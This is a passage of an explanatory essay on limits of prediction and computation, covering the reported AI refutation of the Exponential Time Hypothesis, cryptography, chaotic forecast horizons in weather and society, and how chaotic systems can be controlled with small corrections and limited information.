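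PPSZ, named after its four inventors' initials, goes through the variables in random order. If a few clauses together force a variable's value, PPSZ uses that value, and otherwise it picks one at random. A single run will probably fail, but if the formula has a solution, about 1.307^n runs will probably find one. Theorists worked on this method for more than 25 years but barely lowered the base of the exponential. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, the latest improvement, in July 2026, was in the eighth decimal place. Under ETH, the base could never get arbitrarily close to 1.

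Strong ETH is the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no method solves k-SAT, where each clause has up to k variables, in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If so, brute force is "essentially the fastest possible method", as Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) put it in *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture*. The known methods fitted this pattern. Schöning's, for example, takes about 1.33^n steps for k = 3, 1.8^n for k = 10 and 1.98^n for k = 100, approaching brute force's 2^n as k grows. In the lecture notes *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) tell students that they need to know such techniques to understand why people believe the two hypotheses. That belief was based partly on which methods people had managed to invent.

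### How AI refuted it

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks both hypotheses. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time for a formula with n variables and m clauses, for any fixed k:

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O(…) notation hides constants. The fraction log log n / √log n, which multiplies n in the exponent, tends to zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, which contradicts ETH.

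An internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) without human input, though researchers later helped improve the presentation. Here o(n) means any quantity that grows more slowly than every fixed multiple of n. Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but it still refutes ETH.

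Both algorithms count a formula's solutions instead of searching for one. Counting lets them use algebra, though it sounds harder than searching. If we give each assignment a score of 1 when it satisfies every clause and 0 when it doesn't, the total is the number of solutions. We can sometimes calculate this total without going through the assignments one by one. For example, if a formula with 100 variables splits into two halves that share no variables, we can count the solutions of each half and multiply, which takes about 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100. A counting method can also find a solution if one exists. We set the first variable to true and count again, switch it to false if the count is zero, and then move on to the next variable.

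Real formulas don't split so neatly. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) quotes Kintali's summary, which names four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Sparsification is an older technique that replaces a formula with a manageable number of formulas that have few clauses for their size. The next step ensures that each variable occurs only a few times. A standard way to do this is to replace a variable that occurs 50 times with 50 copies, one for each occurrence, and add clauses that force the copies to agree.

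Interpolation is an algebraic method for working out a function from some of its values, just as two points determine a straight line. If a quantity is hard to calculate at one point but easy at others, we can use the easy values to work out the hard one.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and proof approaches. So people could understand and simplify the result soon after AI found it.

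### Why nothing changed in practice

The fraction in OpenAI's exponent shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is one and the logarithms are to base two, the fraction equals 1 at n = 65,536, so for a formula of that size the bound is no better than brute force. The new algorithm's bound doesn't beat 1.307^n until n reaches about 2^560, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

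The real algorithm starts to help only at even larger sizes. The day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's parameters to calculate the size at which the algorithm stops being a brute-force search. For the version in the paper's main text, that size is 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix is still brute force on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Both versions are therefore much slower than PPSZ on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

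The refutation also has limited consequences in theory. Fortnow points out that it gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, which still takes about 2^n steps for n cities, or for Subset Sum, which still takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. (Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.) Both problems translate into 3-SAT, but the translations add too many variables. Suppose a translation turns 100 cities into 100², or 10,000, variables. Even a 3-SAT method that took only 2^(N/10) steps for N variables would need 2^1000 steps, far more than the 2^100 of the direct method. This approach would give subexponential methods for all of NP only if the exponent for 3-SAT grew more slowly than any fixed power of N, and OpenAI's algorithm is far from that.

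A lower bound can also be true even if the assumption behind it is false. ETH and strong ETH supported lower bounds on many other problems, and each of those bounds now needs a new argument or a counterexample. Computing edit distance, for example, may still take about n² steps.

Someone who argued in September 2026 that 3-SAT's exponential difficulty would hold back a superintelligence was relying on a false hypothesis, but a company with a hard scheduling problem is no better off now that the hypothesis has been refuted. That could change. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time method for linear programming, a common kind of planning problem. It was too slow to be useful, but it encouraged work that led to Narendra Karmarkar's practical method five years later. Fortnow's prediction that no descendant of the ETH algorithm will beat today's SAT solvers is plausible, given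 how far away the threshold is, but it has not been proved, and the algorithm is less than two months old.

### Whether P versus NP is next

P versus NP was still open when Computational Complexity published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on 3 December 2026. In it, Fortnow says he believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of manageable size, whatever its weights. Theorists don't really understand why neural networks work as well as they do. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

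Aaronson also believes that P ≠ NP. He lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when ETH fell and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. But he writes in Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he feels for the first time that a proof is not far off.

He wrote that post because of a different lower bound. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and since the 1960s theorists have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. In October OpenAI's AI proved that 9/4 is achievable, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is. Aaronson had not expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Experts had overestimated how hard 3-SAT is and underestimated how hard multiplying tables is, so it is risky to treat any consensus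 about an unproved bound as settled.

VP ≠ VNP is the closest AI has come to proving P ≠ NP, but the gap is still wide. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of (log n)^(5/4) compared with Anthropic's (log n)^(4/3). Both proofs compress the problem and then use diagonalisation, which means building something that differs from every candidate. Diagonalisation is also used to prove the halting and time hierarchy theorems. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a long research programme aimed at this question.

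On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that the nearest counterpart of the VP ≠ VNP theorem for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates would be weaker than the claim that NP problems need very large circuits. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even that counterpart.

Fortnow's argument that nobody has a good approach is a fair description of the present, but it's weak evidence about the next few decades. A reader commented on his post that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler made it. In November Fortnow admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and said he had given up predicting what it would prove next. He still thinks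 P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't invent on its own.

Even a proof that P = NP might matter less than people expect because, as Fortnow points out, the algorithm could be too slow to use. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, theorists joked that whoever proved P = NP would earn all $7 million by using it to find the other proofs. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, without P = NP. Fortnow would still welcome a fast algorithm for NP problems because he thinks it would speed up work such as curing diseases, without the worry about language models that "might rise up against us". Such an algorithm would also break most of the codes that protect the internet.

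### Codes that are meant to be hard

A codebreaker has to solve whatever instance the codemaker chose, whereas an engineer can often avoid the hard ones. A useful cipher needs almost every key to produce a hard problem. NP-hardness alone isn't enough, because it guarantees only that some inputs are hard.

Cryptographers look for one-way functions. A function f is one-way if a computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time but, when x is chosen at random, no polynomial-time method, even a randomised one, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of x. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover primes of that size from their product in a reasonable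 time.

If P = NP, one-way functions don't exist, because anyone can check a proposed x by calculating f(x). But a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that one-way functions exist or that any cipher is safe, because NP problems might still be easy on average and hard only in the worst case. Impagliazzo named this possible world Heuristica. Multiplication is not one-way for quantum computers, because in 1994 Peter Shor found a fast method for factoring on them. Governments have therefore been adopting "post-quantum" standards based on other problems.

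The refutation of ETH doesn't threaten these codes. A codebreaker could translate the search for a key into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have many more variables than the key has bits. At any realistic size, OpenAI's algorithm would try every combination of those variables, which would take longer than trying every key.

Trying every key is hopeless if the key is long enough. With a 256-bit key, a search that erased one bit per key at Landauer's bound would need the sun's entire output for nearly 3 × 10^22 years. But nobody has proved that a codebreaker has to try every key, and a mathematical shortcut could make nearly all of that search unnecessary.

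AI appears to have found some shortcuts. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, lists a Washington Post report that technology firms were already speeding up their encryption upgrades after government warnings.

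The discovery's importance is hard to judge while its methods are secret. Still, ETH was among the best-known hypotheses in complexity theory, and refuting it broke no ciphers. The assumptions behind particular ciphers are much less famous, but they concern keys of the sizes people use, so a weakness in one can force companies to replace working systems. For forecasting what a superintelligence could do, the problem size at which a new method becomes faster than existing ones matters more than how important the refuted conjecture was.

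### A cipher that no computation can break

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no hardness assumption. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender shifts each letter forward by the amount the key gives, going back to A after Z, and the receiver shifts it back by the same amount.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QXKPLM. Shifts of 16, 4, 17, 15, 9 and 2 turn ATTACK into that text, and shifts of 13, 19, 5, 11, 24 and 9 turn DEFEND into it. For every six-letter message, exactly one key produces QXKPLM, and all keys are equally likely, so intercepting the text doesn't change the relative odds of any two six-letter messages. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the text contains no information about the message except its length.

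Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as unpredictable as the message, which in practice means at least as long. The two sides must also exchange the key secretly in advance and never use it twice. If they reuse it, an eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves only the difference between the two unencrypted messages. In the 1940s the Soviet Union printed duplicate pages of some of its one-time pads, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read part of its secret traffic.

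## How far ahead can a chaotic system be forecast?

A one-time pad is secure because the intercepted text lacks the information a codebreaker needs. Chaos limits forecasters in a similar way. It may be easy to calculate what a chaotic system will do next, but today's measurements leave out the fine detail that determines what it will do much later.

### The horizon formula

Take two copies of a system that start in almost the same state. If the system is chaotic, the gap between them grows exponentially, so a gap of δ becomes about δe^(λt) after a time t. The average growth rate, λ, is the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast stays useful until the gap reaches the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

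T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold improvement in the initial measurement adds the same fixed amount of time.

Heninger's example is a pinball that bounces between round pins. Suppose two balls travel along parallel paths a distance δ apart and hit a pin of radius R almost head-on. (R includes the radius of the ball.) The pin's surface is curved, so the balls leave in directions that differ by an angle of about 2δ/R. By the time they have travelled a distance d to the next pin, they are about δ(1 + 2d/R) apart. If d is twice R, the gap has grown fivefold. With fivefold growth at every bounce, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and a forecaster who can tolerate an error of one centimetre gets these horizons:

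| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 10^-10 m (the size of an atom) | 11.4 |
| 10^-16 m (a million times smaller) | 20.0 |

A millionfold better measurement therefore extends the forecast by only about nine bounces, and quantum mechanics limits how much further measurement can improve. If the ball weighs 80 grams and bounces ten times a second, the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from tracking it more precisely than roughly 10^-17 metres, which allows a forecast of about 21 bounces. Given the fivefold growth in error, no superintelligence could predict the thirtieth. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* finds the same pattern in a simple equation that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 at each step, where a millionfold better measurement extends the forecast from 49 steps to 74.

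Knowing that a system is chaotic is not much use without an estimate of λ. Lorenz (1975) remarked that the theory behind the decay of predictability doesn't give the rate of decay. The solar system is chaotic, but small errors in the planets' positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so chaos doesn't prevent us from planning a mission to Mars.

### Why smaller errors may stop helping

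According to the formula, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like by making δ small enough. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that some fluids have a finite forecast horizon, which no reduction in the initial error can extend.

The argument depends on small eddies changing faster than large ones. Palmer (2024) illustrates this in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast large storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller eddies, but errors in those eddies double twice as fast, so the forecast extends by only 3.5 days. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so no number of halvings can extend the forecast beyond 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

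The sum is finite only if turnover time shrinks quickly enough as eddies get smaller. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a seminar at the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the condition for an error that takes about one turnover of an eddy to spread to eddies twice as large. If the energy of the flow falls with wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) as k^(-p), the turnover time is proportional to k^(-(3-p)/2), and the total time is finite if p is less than 3. In three-dimensional turbulence p is about 5/3, so each halving of the eddy size multiplies the turnover time by 0.63, and the total is about 2.7 times the first term. If p is 3, every step takes equally long and the sum is infinite.

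*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error, δ. In turbulence the rate is roughly proportional to 1/δ², so the square of the error grows steadily, and even an error that starts near zero reaches Δ in a finite time. An initial error of a tenth of Δ already gives 99% of the longest possible horizon, so making it smaller gains almost nothing.

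In real fluids, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. Below that size, errors go back to growing exponentially, so better measurements can again extend the forecast, but only very slightly. For a wind of 10 metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, the scaling that Valadão and colleagues use implies that gaining another 100 seconds would require an initial error about 10^13,700 times smaller. The random motion of molecules makes such precision meaningless.

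Lorenz's horizon still rests on a physical argument, not a theorem about the atmosphere. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, strictly have such a horizon. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) accepts the effect but argues that Palmer misidentified its mathematical origin. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's original calculation is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 energy spectrum.

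### How close weather forecasts are to the limit

Forecasters often judge a weather forecast by how well its predicted departures from normal correlate with the real ones, and treat 0.6 as the lowest useful correlation. In tests reported in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), good AI models stayed above 0.6 for about nine days. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. They also observe that forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace while computing power has grown exponentially, as one would expect from the horizon formula.

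In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested directly for a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. They ran a conventional physics-based model, ICON, five times from slightly different starting states and timed how long the runs took to drift apart by a set amount. They repeated this with progressively smaller differences, from the size of today's typical errors down to a thousandth of that. At first, each reduction added the same amount of time, as in ordinary chaos. Below about 10% of today's errors, the gains shrank, and the forecast limit levelled off at 12–13 days.

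This fits Lorenz's argument, because the atmosphere's energy spectrum has a slope near 3 for large weather systems and near 5/3 below about 400 km. Errors in today's forecasts are mostly too large for the small eddies to matter. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly concluded that errors at large scales may often be what limits regional forecasts.

The limit depends on the simulation and on how much error counts as too much. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists earlier estimates of about 15 days if initial errors fell tenfold and, with nearly perfect measurements, 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. If the simulations are right, a superintelligence with superb instruments could forecast daily weather several days further ahead than is possible today, and perhaps a week or more further in some places.

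AI models don't reliably reproduce this limit. Selz and Craig tested six, and none showed the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely. Others seemed to have a limit, at 15–17 days in the clearest cases, but it came from numerical noise. In two of the models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor.

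Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather consists of separate AI models that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, error growth becomes more like that in a physics-based model, but the forecasts get worse. The 24-hour model is useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour model for only 2.0. An AI model apparently learns the average effect of small eddies without the errors that come from tracking them. This improves its forecasts but makes it a poor guide to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, since errors may grow differently in the model than in the atmosphere.

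### A month-long forecast made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with the AI model GraphCast. They adjusted its starting state in small steps until its forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%. In 61 cases they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of later weather, and those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

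No real forecaster could do this, because the method requires the weather it is supposed to predict. Forecasts that Vonich and Hakim fitted to only the first 14 days still kept some advantage until about day 30. But anyone who knew the weather up to day 14 could start an ordinary forecast then and expect it to be useful until about day 23.

The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes instead of describing the atmosphere better. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting state unchanged. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting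 state.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. On a different measure of error, GraphCast's gain from the new starting states fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original improvement therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't tell how much of the improvement came from correcting the starting state and how much from overfitting. A convincing test would have to choose the starting state using only observations made before the forecast began.

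### What stays predictable

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable even when individual events are not. A pinball player can't foresee the thirtieth bounce but can learn from many games how often the ball drains on the left. Slow parts of a system may also stay predictable for longer than fast ones. The ocean changes slowly, so forecasters can often predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead.

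Sometimes the statistics are unpredictable too. A system may have several different patterns of behaviour and settle into one depending on exactly where it starts, or its pattern may change chaotically. Some regularities can survive even then, such as the energy spectrum of a turbulent fluid. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, though it could not recover the information that chaos has made inaccessible.

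Probabilities are often good enough to act on. According to Palmer, weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the runs stay close together, the weather is predictable at that time, and if they spread out, forecasters can still estimate the probability of a storm. Relief agencies now send food and medicine in advance when that probability passes a threshold. An agent that can also influence the system may need to predict even less.

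### Whether brains amplify small differences

Heninger and Johnson's evidence for chaos in the brain comes from single neurons, small networks and the sense organs of living animals, not from whole brains. Chaos in neurons can make a person unpredictable only if small differences keep growing from molecules to cells, circuits and finally decisions. If any level damps them out, the larger levels may be quite predictable.

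An experiment on rats shows how hard it is to follow this chain. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra electrical pulse in a single neuron of the cortex causes about 28 extra pulses in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the disturbance would involve thousands of neurons within a few steps. But an average over many neurons can be steady even when each one is erratic, and London and colleagues took their result as a sign that the cortex carries information mostly in average firing rates, since the exact timing of pulses would be too noisy.

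Everyday behaviour probably varies in the same way. People give the same answer when asked their name even if a few of their neurons fire differently, but a choice between two jobs may be far more sensitive to such changes when the person is undecided. Nobody has measured how much of human behaviour is this sensitive, partly because researchers can't return a living brain to an earlier state to see whether it does the same thing again.

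Heninger and Johnson also conclude that if neurons are chaotic, a software copy of a brain may need to include individual proteins or even atoms, because a simplified model leaves out details that later matter. This is a serious problem if the copy has to predict what a particular person will do next. It matters less if the copy only has to behave as that person typically would, at least if the chaos is of the simpler kind whose statistics stay fixed.

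### Social forecasts and unexplained error

The evidence that societies are chaotic is weaker still. Barak and Edelman assume that societies become unpredictable beyond some horizon, and *Limits of the Technological Singularity* lists economic and stock market models among its chaotic systems without testing whether real economies behave like them. A model of an economy can be chaotic even if the economy is not. Meteorologists can trust ICON's error growth to some extent because they know the equations of fluid flow and can check their forecasts every day, but there are no comparable equations for an election.

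Researchers do have records of failed predictions. The best known is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams thousands of pieces of information about roughly 4,200 American children and their families, from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and only about 5% in the other four outcomes, barely better than a simple model with four variables.

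This result is now mainly of historical interest because the teams used the methods of 2017. It also didn't establish a limit on how much can be predicted. Some of the unexplained variation may have been predictable from facts that the surveys missed, such as a good teacher or a parent's failing business. The survey answers contained mistakes, and the teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from. Some of what mattered happened after the age of nine, though better data might have given some warning of that too. In the pinball case, by contrast, the known minimum error and the known rate at which errors grow together rule out a forecast of the thirtieth bounce.

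Contests between AI and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, don't show the limit of forecasting accuracy either. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them on questions that nobody can answer yet. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, and the institute projected that AI would match them around late 2026.

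If AI overtakes the superforecasters, that will show that people had not reached the best possible accuracy, but not how much more improvement is possible. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, given everything that anyone could find out beforehand. Even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.09 on it. A score of 0.08 might therefore come from perfect forecasts of very uncertain events or from mediocre forecasts of easier ones. A tie would be just as hard to interpret, because people and AI might both be missing the same information.

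### How to measure a social ceiling

Researchers can sometimes rerun a small piece of history. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and attracted more than 14,000 visitors. They assigned many visitors to one of eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but any other song could be a hit in one world and a flop in another.

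The differences between the worlds limit how accurately anyone can forecast from only the songs and the kind of people who will listen to them. Someone who also knew each visitor's tastes and the order in which they would arrive might do better, so the limit depends on what the forecaster can observe.

For elections, wars and recessions, which nobody can rerun, researchers could adapt Selz and Craig's method. They would ask many forecasters, human and AI, the same questions at lead times from a week to several years, then repeatedly halve the error in the forecasters' data about the present, for example with larger polls or newer economic data. If each halving extended the horizon by about the same number of weeks, the events would look like ordinary chaos, and the size of the gain would give an estimate of λ. If the gains shrank to almost nothing, there might be a fixed horizon like the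 one Lorenz proposed for the weather. To rule out that all the forecasters lacked the same crucial fact, the researchers would also have to add new kinds of information, such as private records or interviews with decision-makers, and see whether the horizon moved.

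## Can a system be steered without being predicted?

Chaos rules out long forecasts, but an agent that can act on a system may not need them. A helmsman can bring a ship into harbour without predicting every gust. The best-known statement of this idea is a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

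The wording is probably that of the physicist Freeman Dyson, who included it in his 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions* while recalling a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* classes it as Dyson's description of the idea rather than a direct quotation, and Gwern also thinks it unclear whether von Neumann used those words. Dyson worded the remark differently when he told the story again about twenty years later.

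According to Dyson, von Neumann was talking about the weather. A powerful enough computer would show which parts of the atmosphere were unstable, and aeroplanes carrying smoke generators would then warm or cool the air there, for example to stop a hurricane before it formed. Von Neumann expected this to be routine by the 1960s. Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong because he didn't know about chaos. A small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable motion to another.

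Dyson's objection holds for a single push. The effect of the push grows over time, but the forecast error grows at about the same rate. Unless the push is larger than the error in the original measurements, nobody can tell where it will send the system. A controller that keeps measuring and correcting has a much better chance of steering the system.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The system passes close to each of them from time to time but soon drifts away. The method in *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) is to choose a useful orbit, wait until the system comes near it, and then keep the system there with tiny corrections.

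Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the logistic map, a simple model of a population that breeds and then runs short of food:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r is a growth setting that the controller can adjust slightly. When r is 3.8, the population varies chaotically. Their formulas give these steps for the simplest orbit, a population that stays the same:

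1. **Find the target.** A population of exactly 1 − 1/r, or 0.7368, would never change.
2. **Measure the instability.** Near the target, each step multiplies the error by 2 − r, or −1.8. The error grows by 80% and switches sides.
3. **Measure the effect of the control.** Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next population by about 0.194Δr.
4. **Wait.** The controller does nothing until x happens to come close to 0.7368.
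5. **Correct.** It then sets Δr to 9.28 times the current error, which cancels the error expected at the next step.

Suppose the population reaches 0.7418, which is 0.005 too high:

| Step | x with r fixed at 3.8 | r chosen by the controller | x with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7418 | – | 0.7418 |
| 1 | 0.7277 | 3.8464 | 0.7366 |
| 2 | 0.7529 | 3.7981 | 0.7368 |
| 3 | 0.7070 | 3.8000 | 0.7368 |
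| 4 | 0.7872 | 3.8000 | 0.7368 |
| 5 | 0.6365 | 3.8000 | 0.7368 |
| 6 | 0.8792 | 3.8000 | 0.7368 |

The controller never has to predict more than one step ahead, and it doesn't need the equation. The Caltech lecture notes *Controlling Chaos* describe how to find the target by searching past measurements for near-repeats, estimate its instability from the measurements that followed, and learn the effect of the control by changing it slightly.

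Smaller corrections mean a longer wait. If r can change by at most 0.05, x has to come within about 0.0054 of the target before control can begin. If the population spent equal time at every value in its range, from about 0.18 to 0.95, that would take about 70 steps on average. If r could change by at most 0.005, it would take about 700. A controller can shorten the wait by using the butterfly effect. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment in which small pushes quickly brought a chaotic system to a chosen state.

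Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can even be an advantage. Small adjustments change a stable machine's behaviour only slightly, but in a chaotic machine they can select any of a large number of very different orbits. The adjustments can't create an orbit that the machine doesn't already have.

### Sixty-four hours of control

William Ditto and colleagues first used the method in a laboratory in 1990. They clamped the bottom of a thin, 10 cm metal ribbon whose stiffness changed in a magnetic field. A field that rose and fell 0.85 times a second made the ribbon sway chaotically. A sensor recorded the ribbon's position once per cycle, and they used 2,350 of these readings to locate the simplest orbit and work out how the ribbon behaved near it.

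They then held the ribbon on that orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with corrections of at most 9%. Nobody could have forecast the ribbon's uncontrolled motion that far ahead. They could also switch the ribbon to a two-cycle orbit and back. Boccaletti and colleagues list similar successes with lasers, electronic circuits and chemical reactions.

The ribbon was an easy case in one respect, because the controller's calculations took only about a thousandth of a cycle. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method to systems that change as fast as the controller can respond, by calculating each correction one or more cycles early. The controller then has to predict further ahead, which gives its measurement errors longer to grow. With a delay of ten steps in the logistic example, an error grows by a factor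 of 1.8^10, so the controller needs measurements about 360 times as precise.

### How many bits control takes

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum flow of information that control requires. It applies to linear systems, in which errors grow by fixed factors. Suppose an unstable system has several independent patterns of error, and that each step multiplies them by factors a₁, a₂ and so on. To keep the errors bounded, the controller must receive information at a rate of

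R > Σ log₂|aᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum includes only the factors larger than one in size. A pattern that shrinks by itself needs no information.

With one pattern, if the controller can locate the error only to within a range of width w, that range grows to aw one step later. A message with M possible values can divide the range into M parts, which at best reduces the uncertainty to aw/M. If M is less than a, the uncertainty grows without limit, however clever the controller is.

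Errors in the pinball example grow fivefold at each bounce, so control needs more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if the list of possible messages must be the same length at every step, the shortest list that works has one more entry than the whole-number part of the growth factor a, which means six messages for the pinball.

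Near its target, the logistic map has a growth factor of 1.8, so one bit per step is enough. If the error is between -C and C, one bit gives its sign, and the controller can then shift the next state so that the new error is at most 0.9C, plus any outside disturbance. If disturbances never exceed B, repeating this brings the error down to about 10B. When rare disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the controller of Kostina and colleagues sometimes uses its bit to check whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller tries larger and larger ranges until one contains the error.

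Nonlinear systems are more complicated than linear ones. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that keeping a nonlinear system near one point is a fundamentally different problem from bringing it under control from any starting state. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that the sum of a nonlinear system's error growth rates isn't automatically the data rate needed to control it.

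*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. The result covers noisy and nonlinear systems. Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has one bit of it, and four equally likely states have two. More precise control takes more information per second. If a switch flips at random once a second on average, keeping it in the right position 70% of the time takes at least 0.5 bits a second, 90% takes at least 2.5, and 99% takes at least 6.5.

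### What a controller gains by looking

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that measure a system with controllers that act blindly. Their main theorem is

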